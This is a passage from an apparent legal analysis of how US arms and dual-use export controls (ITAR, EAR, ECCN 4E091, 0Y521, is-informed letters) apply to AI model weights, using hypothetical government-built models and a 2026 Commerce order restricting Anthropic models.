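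Classification has a further consequence. All classified articles on the list are "significant military equipment", a designation for items that warrant special export controls.

### Why general-purpose models fit the list badly

Most entries are written for items that have a specific purpose, or at least a measurable level of performance. A general-purpose language model can help plan both a military operation and a school timetable. Its developers did not design it for either task, so it would usually fall outside the "specially designed" entries through the exclusion for general-purpose software. Most of what the model has learned is also public or commonly taught, and that knowledge is not required for any particular weapon.

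Entries that define software by what it can do are harder to apply. One covers software that "can be used" to simulate battle management. It probably covers only software with some real connection to military simulation, such as built-in data on forces and weapons. The text contains no such limit, but one can be inferred because the literal reading would be unworkable. Read literally, the entry would include almost any capable chatbot, and arguably a spreadsheet, which would put a large part of the commercial software industry under the ITAR. The State Department has shown no sign of adopting that reading.

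The rules could also cover a system because of what it can do. Under § 120.3, the State Department may designate an article that provides "equivalent performance capabilities" to a listed one. If a general-purpose model predicted radar cross sections as well as the listed software does, the department could argue that the model is equivalent. The developer could reply that the ITAR measure software's performance by how well it carries out "a designated function", and that nobody designated this function for the model. That reply seems much weaker if somebody trained the model to do the task than if the model merely happens to be good at it.

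The State Department can also add articles to the list, and must do so if it determines that an article provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage" that warrants control. The article goes into Category XXI until the department writes a proper entry for it. The director of DDTC's policy office makes that designation, and the Defense Department must concur in designations on the list. The State Department must consider what the article can do and how other countries control it.

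A final rule in the Federal Register (2025) shows how the department has handled a technology with both military and scientific uses. The department had decided that certain uncrewed underwater vessels gave a critical advantage. The entry covers vessels rated above 3,000 pounds that can operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles. The department then exempted some of these vessels because they were also highly suitable for scientific research and specific commercial operations. It could treat advanced AI similarly, with a capability threshold and an exemption for research. But an AI threshold would be much harder to write, because a model's abilities are harder to measure than a vessel's weight and can change with further training.

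### Training on controlled data

Suppose the laboratory trains the science model on unclassified reports about missile nose cones, and those reports are ITAR technical data. The regulations do not address whether the weights would then be on the Munitions List too, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

The best argument for control is the integration rule in § 120.11(c), under which defense articles "remain subject to this subchapter following incorporation or integration into any item" that is not on the list. Technical data are defense articles, so if training incorporates the reports into the weights, the information stays controlled, and the laboratory cannot send the weights abroad without sending the information too. Language models can also memorize passages from their training data and repeat them when prompted. A model that repeats passages from the reports seems to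 be one of the "other items that reveal technical data".

On the other side, training adjusts a very large number of values slightly in response to each document, and usually nobody can find or remove the part of the file that corresponds to one report. The weights therefore do not contain a report in the way that a truck contains a listed radio. Similarly, an engineer who has read the reports does not become a defense article, although the engineer is not allowed to pass on what they say. The wording of the list also supports this view. The drafters wrote entries for items developed "using classified information", but they do not seem to have written similar entries for items developed using unclassified technical data.

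Neither argument works for every model. A model that can reproduce the nose cone reports should need a license, but it would be strange to require one for a model that was trained on a few of them among millions of other documents and cannot reproduce any. The most sensible test is probably whether a user can extract the controlled information from the weights.

It makes more sense to ask whether a model's weights reveal controlled information that the developer put into them than whether the model can produce controlled answers. If that ability were enough, the test that Just Security reported suggests that the weights of ordinary commercial chatbots would be defense articles. Answers that a model works out from public sources are better dealt with separately.

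A laboratory could test its model by trying to extract the reports, but a failed attempt would not prove that nobody else could succeed. It would be safer to keep controlled documents out of the training data and store them in a separate database that the model searches when an authorized user asks a question. The laboratory could then send the weights to Japan without the database. If it has already trained on the documents, it should treat the weights as controlled until DDTC tells it otherwise.

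### Asking DDTC to decide

An exporter that cannot tell whether an item is on the list can ask DDTC for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination. The applicant submits an electronic form and need not register with DDTC first. DDTC consults the Defense and Commerce Departments, along with other agencies and industry where appropriate. It considers the item's form, fit, function and performance, and the history of its design and use. For software, "form" means the design, logic flow and algorithms.

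DDTC must give a preliminary response within ten working days of receiving a complete request. The final answer has no firm deadline, but the applicant can ask for faster handling after 45 days. An applicant who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the deputy assistant secretary for defense trade, who has 30 days to decide, and then to the assistant secretary. The ITAR treat these decisions as exempt from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging agency decisions in court, so an applicant who loses both appeals has few options left.

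Once DDTC determines that an item falls under Commerce's jurisdiction, the item is no longer a defense article unless a later determination or a change to the list supersedes that decision. DDTC also offers advisory opinions, but they do not bind the State Department in the same way. A determination concerns a particular article, so if the laboratory later trained the model to do something new and militarily useful, it could not assume that the determination still applied.

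The text of § 120.4 allows a government agency to use this procedure, which is available whenever "doubt exists" about an item. In practice, officials at the Energy Department might prefer to call their counterparts at the State Department. An informal understanding could be enough for the agency, but it would give the contractor that runs the laboratory much less protection. The contractor therefore has more reason to file, but it would need the agency's help to document the model's history.

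### The two examples

The defense model is on the Munitions List. It is classified, so Category XVII covers it if no other entry does, and the company does not need to ask DDTC whether the ITAR apply. More specific entries probably cover it. A military planning model that simulates operations fits the battle management entry, and a model that connects to weapons might also be a command and control system. The company should determine which entry applies before it seeks a license or claims an exemption, such as the one in Section 126.4 for transfers by or for the US government.

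Declassifying the defense model would probably not remove it from the arms export rules. The battle management entry would still apply, and the Defense Department's funding of the model's development could be a separate ground for control. The company could try to show that the contract also covered civil uses, but that exception applies only to the funding ground, not to the battle management entry.

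The science model is probably not on the list. It is unclassified, the laboratory trained it on ordinary research data, and the list has no general entry for software that proposes new materials or plans experiments. But several changes could put it on the list.

| Change to the science model | Relevant rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An authorized official classifies the weights | Category XVII | On the list |
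| The laboratory trains it to predict radar cross sections | Category XIII(i) | On the list |
| The laboratory trains it to simulate the effects of nuclear detonations | Category XVI(b) | On the list, unless nuclear law governs the export instead |
| The Defense Department funds its development and the contract does not mention civil uses | Category XI(a)(7) | Uncertain, with a higher risk if the laboratory delivers it as part of a hardware system |
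| The laboratory trains it on unclassified ITAR technical data | § 120.11(c) | Disputed, so the laboratory should ask DDTC |
| The State Department determines that it gives a critical military advantage | Category XXI | On the list |
| The Japanese institute decides to use it for defense research | Note to § 120.3 | No change for that reason alone |

Of these examples, the radar tool is the one a materials laboratory is most likely to run into by accident. A team that wants better coatings might add a tool for predicting how they reflect radar, and that tool could be on the list even though the rest of the model is not. Under the integration rule, the tool would remain subject to the ITAR after the team built it into the model. The laboratory should review the model again before each transfer, and either remove any such tool from the Japanese copy or get State Department approval for it.

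## Whether model weights are on the list of controlled dual-use items

The science model is probably not on the Munitions List, so the laboratory has to classify it under the EAR. Since November 19, 2026, the Commerce Control List has had no entry specifically for AI model weights. For the 22 months before that, it had ECCN 4E091, which BIS never enforced. That entry still matters because it is the only one BIS has written for weights, and BIS would probably draw on it in writing any replacement.

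### How an exporter finds the right entry

The Commerce Control List has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, and each category has five product groups, lettered A to E. In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Group D is software, and groups A to C are physical things such as equipment and materials.

The exporter compares the item's technical characteristics with the entries in the relevant category. Each entry lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and the exporter checks those reasons against a country chart or a rule cited in the entry. The same item can therefore need a license for export to Brazil but not to Japan. Exporters usually classify items themselves, but they can ask BIS for a formal classification.

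### Technology or software

Whether weights are technology or software affects which entries the laboratory has to check. *Technology Definitions*, from the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that reviews export licenses, reproduces the EAR's definition of technology. A note to the definition lists "models" among the forms technology can take, along with blueprints, diagrams, formulae and engineering designs. In that list, the word most naturally means a physical or mathematical model of a product. It does not refer to AI, since it was in the definition long before language models existed.

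15 CFR 772.1 defines software as programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute. Weights do not fit this definition well, because a weights file contains numbers rather than instructions. A separate program reads the numbers and does the arithmetic. But weights are also unlike most technology, from which an engineer can learn how to do something.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, put model weights in a new technology entry, 4E091, but its preamble described AI models as "software programs". The two positions are compatible if the model is the program and the weights are information needed to use it. BIS did not make that argument explicitly, though it did point out that a model without trained weights produces meaningless outputs.

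Weights alone are probably better classified as technology, and weights that come with the code to run them as software, but no current entry settles the question. The list has both a software entry and a technology entry for most subjects, so a careful laboratory would check both.

### What 4E091 covered

The entry controlled the "parameters" of any AI model whose training took 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. BIS used training computation as a proxy for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures if they became available. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because the weights of models trained with less computation were already on servers around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models.

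BIS gave several reasons for controlling the weights rather than the code. Other developers can often find or reconstruct a model's architecture, but they need thousands of advanced chips and months of work to train new weights. Someone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily, and the effects of a single theft could be permanent.

The entry required a license for every destination, but it had two large exclusions. The first was for published weights, along with models that someone had made by training published weights further. A laboratory that adapted an open-weight model such as Trinity Large with federal data would usually have stayed outside the entry. It would have lost the exclusion only if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or more than 25 percent of the relevant training total if that was higher. (The preamble gives the first figure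 as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry itself is the legal text.)

The second exclusion was for closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. The threshold was the number of operations a developer would need to train a model that matched the open one on widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. If that number was 2 × 10²⁶, for example, the entry did not cover closed models trained with fewer operations. The threshold would have risen as open models improved, even if a foreign developer made the improvement. Exporters could rely on technical opinions about the threshold from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, so the department might have helped decide whether its own laboratories' models were controlled.

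BIS treated 18 foreign destinations more favorably, including Japan and the United Kingdom. A new license exception, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let exporters send controlled weights without a license to organizations based in those destinations if the recipient had certain security measures. When the exception did not apply, BIS would presume approval of license applications for the 18 destinations and denial for anywhere else, including India and Switzerland. The license requirement also did not apply to deemed exports to employees of organizations based in the United States or the 18 destinations, so releasing weights to a visiting researcher employed by the Japanese institute would not have triggered it.

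BIS called this the only license exception available for 4E091. On that reading, an agency sharing a government-built model could not have used License Exception GOV, the usual one for government transfers. But the rule was inconsistent, because another provision kept part of GOV available for a group of items that included 4E091.

BIS also extended the entry to some models trained abroad, through a "foreign direct product" rule. Rules of this kind apply US export controls to foreign-made items that depend on US technology. This one applied if the developer had trained the model on certain advanced chips or servers that were subject to the EAR. If a joint American and Japanese team had trained a large enough closed model in Japan on such servers, the weights would have been subject to US rules even if they had never been in the United States. Further training on other hardware would not have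 changed that.

The AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict hosted access. BIS wrote that foreign users would keep access to even the most capable models through applications and programming interfaces, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". This is further evidence that, as late as January 2025, BIS did not consider logging in to a model to be an export of its weights.

### A worked example

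The entry's technical notes include a way to estimate the number of operations. Suppose a model has N weights and uses all of them for every piece of training data. For each piece, running the model forward takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working backward to calculate how to adjust the weights takes about 4N more. Training on D pieces therefore takes about 6ND operations.

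The Energy Department plans to train models with up to a trillion parameters. Suppose the science model is that large and the laboratory trains it on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words:

6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is 60 percent of the old threshold. The model would have reached the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

The result could have been much lower if the science model were a "mixture of experts", as many large models are. Such models use only some of their weights for each token, but the BIS formula assumes that a model uses all of them. If the science model used 50 billion of its trillion weights for each token, training on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6 percent of the threshold. A model's size on disk would therefore have been a poor guide to whether it needed a license.

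If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the exporter also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the exporter had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose the laboratory's original 6 × 10²⁵ run relied on text from a company's closed model for 15 percent of its training, and the company had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train that model. The total would have been at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. This rule could easily have applied to laboratories that use commercial models to prepare training data, and they might not have known how much computation the company had used.

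Even above the threshold, the transfer to Japan would probably not have needed a license if the institute met the security conditions. The defense model would not have been affected, because it falls under the ITAR.

### The end of 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. On May 13, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS did not amend the Code of Federal Regulations at that point, so 4E091 remained on the published list, although BIS declined to enforce it. The entry was still there in the summer of 2026.

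BIS formalized the rescission in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule removed 4E091 along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The few chip provisions that BIS kept do not control weights.

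### Entries that could still cover a specialized model

The Commerce Control List still has many entries for software and technology with particular uses, and a model could fall under one of them. These are some that a national laboratory might need to check.

| What the laboratory trains the model to do | Entries to check |
|---|---|
| Create or deliver software that breaks into computers | 4D004 (software) and 4E001.c (technology) |
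| Break or bypass encryption | 5A004 (systems) and 5D002 (software) |
| Design advanced AI chips or servers | 3D001 and 4D090 (software), 3E001 and 4E001 (technology) |
| Develop certain composite materials | 1D002 (software) |

Most of these entries do not cover a general-purpose model merely because it is good at the relevant task. For example, 4D090 covers software "specially designed" or modified for developing or producing certain advanced computers. A chatbot that can answer questions about circuit layout would not meet that test, but a model trained for chip design might.

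The technology entries have a similar limit, because they generally control only technology that is "required" for a listed item. The EAR define this as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance or function. If a general model can write intrusion software, nobody can identify which portion of its weights is responsible. The argument for control is stronger if the laboratory took an ordinary model and trained it specifically to find and exploit security flaws, because the difference between the two sets of weights is then largely responsible for the new ability. BIS does not appear to have ruled on this. The relevant technology entry also excludes disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, so a model for defensive work may not be controlled.

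Model weights do not encrypt anything, but the software that runs the model for many users normally encrypts their connections, so encryption controls can still affect a transfer. Entry 5A002 covers certain equipment that uses encryption keys longer than 56 bits, a length that almost all modern products exceed, and 5D002 covers the corresponding software. Because encryption items have broad exclusions and a license exception, these controls will seldom stop a transfer to Japan, but the laboratory should classify the software package separately from the weights.

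The composites entry matters most for the science model, whose purpose is to propose new materials. It covers software for developing several kinds of composites, even if the software was not specially designed for that purpose. It probably does not cover a general materials model that only occasionally suggests a composite, since otherwise much ordinary scientific software would need a license. If the laboratory added a module for designing carbon composites, it should assume that the entry covers the module and look for a license exception before sending it to Japan.

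An item that matches an entry on the list does not always need an export license. The national security controls on 4E001.c apply to nearly every country, including Japan, but a license exception for cybersecurity items allows many of those exports without a license. The controls on 4D090 mainly apply to countries that the United States considers a security or diversion risk, so that entry probably would not require a license to send a server-design model to Japan.

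### EAR99

If no entry fits, the science model is EAR99, the class for unlisted items. This is the most likely result for the model as described. The laboratory could then send the weights to the Japanese institute without a license or a license exception such as GOV.

Even if the weights were EAR99, the laboratory would need a license to send them to an embargoed country or to anyone BIS has barred from receiving US exports. It would also need one if it knew that the recipient planned to use them for certain prohibited purposes, such as developing chemical weapons. Commerce can also require a license for an unlisted item by sending a particular company a notice called an is-informed letter. The weights could fall outside the EAR altogether if the laboratory published them.

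The laboratory should keep a written record of how it classified the model as EAR99, including the entries it rejected and the version it examined. Further training could bring a later version under one of those entries.

### When the servers need a license but the weights do not

If a foreign government wants a complete system, with the weights already installed on servers, the exporter has to classify the hardware separately. Entry 4A090 covers computers containing advanced chips, which BIS defines mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more meets the main test. Nvidia's H100, widely used to train and run large models, has a TPP of about 15,800.

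Under the November 2026 rule, BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a high risk of diversion. According to Morrison Foerster, these requirements add to the restored license requirements for three groups of countries that were already restricted. Japan and the United Kingdom are not on the new list or in those groups.

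If the Energy Department's next partner were a Brazilian government institute, the laboratory could send it the science model's weights as an EAR99 file without a license. It would need a license or an exemption to send the same weights installed on servers with H100 chips. BIS's exception for recipients that are part of American companies would not help a foreign government. The institute could instead run the weights on computers it already had.

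The rule also has a condition that could affect servers in Japan. An exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total, or roughly 760 H100 chips. Data centers that share workloads over a network count together. A materials institute that used its servers only for its own research would not come near this limit, but a national computing center that rented out spare capacity might.

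That condition still applies after delivery. If the Japanese center later began supplying that much computing power to a Chinese company, the center's owner or operator would need a license, even if it had not been a party to the original export. BIS would decide such applications case by case. Before shipping anything, the laboratory should therefore ask how the institute's data center operates and limit outside use in the agreement.

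The rule does not treat remote use of a computer as an export in itself. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. The license requirement applies to chips exported or transferred to a data center. If the science model stays on servers in Tennessee and the Japanese institute has only hosted access, nobody exports a chip, so the new rule does not apply.

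BIS can change the list quickly because ECRA exempts its rules from the usual requirement to propose them and wait for public comments. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on November 16, and it took effect three days later, with a 30-day allowance for some shipments already in transit. A laboratory that classified a system in October would have had to check the classification again before shipping the system in late November.

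## How Commerce can restrict a model that is on no list

Commerce could later impose license requirements on the science model even if it is classified as EAR99, because Commerce has several powers over unlisted items. In June 2026, Commerce used two of these powers to restrict AI models from Anthropic, then withdrew the restriction 18 days later.

### Controls based on the user and the use

Part 744 of the EAR requires a license for otherwise unrestricted exports if the exporter knows that the item is going to certain users or for certain uses. Knowledge includes awareness that such a user or use is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the rules by not asking. Sections 744.2 to 744.4 cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. The chemical and biological rule applies to every destination, including Japan. If the laboratory learned that someone at the Japanese institute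 planned to use the science model to design a nerve agent, it would need a license to send the weights.

The military rules apply only to listed countries. Section 744.21, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, from BIS, requires a license to send any item subject to the EAR to a military user in Russia or Belarus. For Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela, it covers only items under the control-list entries named in a supplement. An EAR99 model could therefore go to a Chinese military user without a license, unless another rule restricted that user or BIS had told the exporter to apply for one.

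A separate rule on military intelligence partly closes this gap. Section 744.22, in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers every item subject to the EAR. It applies to the military intelligence organizations of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and of the countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial. Neither military rule lists Japan or the United Kingdom.

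The limits on helping foreign weapons programs apply even without an export. In 2021, BIS implemented ECRA by writing similar limits on helping foreign military intelligence services. A laboratory that knowingly hosted a model for Chinese military intelligence would probably need a license under the 2021 rules.

### Letters to a single company

The government often knows more about a customer than the exporter does, so most of the rules in Part 744 let BIS send an is-informed letter about particular transactions. The letter can take effect immediately and need not be public. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

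A letter requires less agreement within the government than some much smaller steps. A committee with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury must approve adding even one foreign company to BIS's list of military end users. A letter under the same rule needs the approval of only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration. That official can also give the notice orally, as long as a written version follows within two working days.

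### Powers over new technology

ECRA has a separate procedure for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817). First, the president leads a process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify the technologies. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed each technology and how controls would affect American development, and they must allow public comment. The Secretary of Commerce then sets controls on those technologies. These can include interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a license.

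BIS also has a more public way to control a new item quickly. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) created five temporary classifications, known together as 0Y521, for items that should be controlled but do not match an existing entry. Software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. An item qualifies if it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or if foreign policy reasons justify control.

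A 0Y521 classification lasts a year. BIS can extend it for two more years, generally only if the United States has proposed that other countries adopt the control. The head of BIS can extend it further on national security or foreign policy grounds. BIS considers license applications case by case, but exporters cannot challenge the classification itself through the normal appeals process.

BIS has used 0Y521 for AI software at least once, in January 2020, when it added software for training a neural network to find objects in geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs. The entry described four technical features, so developers could check whether their own software had them. After two extensions, the entry was due to expire on January 6, 2023, when the software would become EAR99 unless BIS acted again. The June 2026 version of the list, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part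 774*, still showed that date and listed no AI model.

| Power | Who decides | Where it applies | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter under the military rule (§ 744.21) | BIS | Exports that risk reaching military users in seven countries | Not required |
| Letter under the military-intelligence rule (§ 744.22) | BIS | Exports that risk reaching military intelligence in the listed countries | Not required |
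| Interim control on emerging technology (§ 4817) | Commerce, after several agencies identify the technology | Any country | Comment period during identification |
| 0Y521 classification | Commerce, with the agreement of Defense and State | Every country except Canada | Federal Register |

### The June 2026 order and its withdrawal

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added cybersecurity safeguards. On June 12, after reports that users could bypass some of those safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter about both models. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual license before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign person access to it, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It threatened criminal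 and civil penalties and cited § 744.22(b), the military-intelligence rule, and § 4817(b)(1), the provision on interim controls.

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. After weeks of negotiations, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

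Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26 with a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, to those organizations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted.

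Commerce withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

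### Whether the order was lawful

The government argued that it had to act quickly against a serious risk. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the danger of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. Critics in Congress also objected to the method. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

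Much of the legal criticism is that § 744.22 names only a few countries, while the order covers foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review calls the choice of provision odd, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide requirement.

Commerce has a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. Section 744.22 lets BIS require a license because of the risk of diversion to a listed country, and diversion often runs through a country that is not listed. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Germany, so a ban limited to users in China would be easy to evade.

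But § 744.22 allows BIS to restrict only "specific exports", and a ban on all use by all foreigners does not seem specific. The order covered Canadian programmers and Anthropic's own foreign researchers, and nothing public suggests that Commerce found a particular risk of diversion through them. Lutnick exempted the researchers two weeks later. The government could say that Anthropic had improved its safeguards by then, but that does not explain why the first order had to include the company's own staff.

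Section 4817 suits an order to one company better because it explicitly mentions interim controls by individual notice. But these controls apply to technology that agencies have already identified through the process that includes public comment. Kessler told the committee that the June order had no interagency review and did not need one. He contrasted is-informed letters with license applications, which the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review.

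Kessler was right about § 744.22, which does not require BIS to consult anyone. The argument is weaker for § 4817. BIS asked for public comments in 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, but asking for comments is not the same as identifying a technology. Interim controls are more naturally read as filling the gap between identifying a technology and writing detailed rules for it, though Commerce could argue that they would be useless in an emergency if the full process had to come first. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties raised the same issue and asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

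Section 744.22 covers unlisted items too, so the lack of a published classification for the models is a weak legal argument against a letter issued under it. Other developers can fairly complain about predictability, though. BIS was not enforcing 4E091 and later removed it, so they could not tell from the regulations whether Commerce would restrict their models next. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 to publish the technical limits that concern it. That would take longer and require Defense and State to agree, but every developer could read the result.

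Both legal grounds also require hosted access to count as an export, which is doubtful. The June order was therefore easier to defend legally as a restriction on sending the weights abroad than as a ban on foreign users. A letter that stopped the laboratory from copying the science model's weights to Japan would avoid the weakest part of that order.

### The Legion lawsuit and the limits of court review

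Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes AI software for litigation, challenged the order in court. It filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in the federal district court in Washington on June 23, as reported in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. It asked the court to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

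Legion argued that no existing classification covers access to hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic or political importance. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) considers this argument the most consequential part of the case. The doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the administration's emergency tariffs.

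Another of Legion's arguments concerns "informational materials", such as books and films, which sanctions law protects from regulation. A Harvard Law Review essay states that the EAR lack this protection. That seems right for the EAR in general, but § 4817 prohibits Commerce from using its emerging-technology power on material that the sanctions exemption describes. Legion's argument is therefore more relevant to that part of the order than the essay suggests. It is unsettled whether a model or its answers count as informational materials.

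No ruling or dismissal in Legion's case appears to be public. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that the court has no order left to block. Legion could reply that Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the order. Courts sometimes let a case continue for that reason, but a judge might prefer to wait for another order before deciding such a difficult question.

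Even if a court reached the merits, its powers would be limited. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act on rulemaking and judicial review do not apply to most decisions under ECRA. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that Commerce had no authority to issue it. Courts rarely accept the second argument unless an agency has plainly ignored a limit in the statute. Legion's best example of such a limit may be the skipped process in § 4817, but that argument would not by itself defeat an order that § 744.22 also supports.

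Judges have disagreed about national security claims in a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply chain risk under different laws. In August 2026, a federal judge in California found the designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit then ruled that national security concerns justified excluding Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. The D.C. Circuit also hears appeals from the court where Legion sued, so its deference to the Pentagon is a bad sign for Legion.

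### Whether Commerce could stop a government-built model

These powers matter for the science model but not for the defense model, which is on the Munitions List and so outside the EAR.

Commerce could send an is-informed letter to the contractor that runs the Energy Department laboratory, as it did to Anthropic. The contractor is a private organization and could face penalties for ignoring the letter. It would have to stop the transfer to Japan until it obtained a license or established that an exemption applied, even if the Energy Department wanted to go ahead. A company that led the development of a government model, as Arcee AI does with Genesis-Science-1, would be in the same position.

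Commerce could probably also send a letter to the Energy Department itself, because the EAR's definition of a "person" includes government agencies. But the letter might have little effect, because Section 744.22, like the 0Y521 rule, keeps part of License Exception GOV available. The eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* shows that this part covers exports by US agencies for official use or for certain programs with foreign governments, and extends to some contractor staff. Section 744.22 does not preserve the part of GOV that covers exports the Defense or Energy Department directs in writing, so a company relying only on a written directive would need a license after receiving a letter.

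A letter based on § 4817 could be harder for an agency to avoid. The statute does not mention GOV and lets the Secretary of Commerce decide which exceptions to allow. So Commerce could try to require a license even for an export by the Energy Department, though Energy would probably object that Commerce had skipped the process in which the statute gives the Secretary of Energy a role.

Commerce is unlikely to send a formal letter to another department. Both departments answer to the president, and it would be strange for one to threaten the other with fines over the president's own program. Commerce officials would more likely raise their concerns beforehand, and the laboratory might be told to delay the transfer or remove some capability from the Japanese copy.

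If Commerce did require a license, the Energy Department would be one of the agencies reviewing the application. Disagreements among the agencies follow the procedure in Executive Order 12981, which § 4817 also applies to emerging technology. They go first to an interagency operating committee with a chair from Commerce, then to more senior officials, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president. The committee's chair normally makes the first decision, but ECRA allows a majority vote on emerging technology, so the other departments could outvote Commerce there.

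That procedure covers license applications, not disputes over whether Commerce had the power to send a letter. Executive Order 12146 requires departments that cannot resolve a legal dispute to submit it to the attorney general before going to court. The White House would probably settle a disagreement about policy. The National Security Council helped write the November 2026 chip rule, so White House staff are already directly involved in export control decisions.

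A letter is most likely to affect a government project through one of its suppliers. If the laboratory uses a commercial model in its joint work with Japan and arranges accounts for its partners, a letter to the supplier could end the partners' access within hours. An exemption like the one on June 26 would help the laboratory's foreign employees, but it might not cover a visiting researcher employed by the Japanese institute.

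The institute would be safer with its own copy of the science model, because Commerce could not switch off a model running on servers in Japan. Commerce could still require a license for later versions.

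## When a government agency needs no export license

Federal agencies are subject to the export rules, but exemptions let them make many transfers without a license. The main ones are Section 126.4 of the ITAR, for defense articles and services, and License Exception GOV, for items under the EAR. Neither covers everything an agency might want to send, and both treat an agency's contractors differently from the agency itself.

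### Why agencies need an exemption

US export controls define their terms in ways that cover government agencies as well as companies. The EAR count agencies as "persons", and the ITAR's definition of a "US person" includes federal, state and local government entities. Agencies would also need no exemptions if the rules did not cover them. Under Section 126.4 of the ITAR (eCFR, *Transfers by or for the United States Government*), an agency needs no license to transfer a defense article for one of four listed purposes. For any other purpose, it needs a license or a different exemption.

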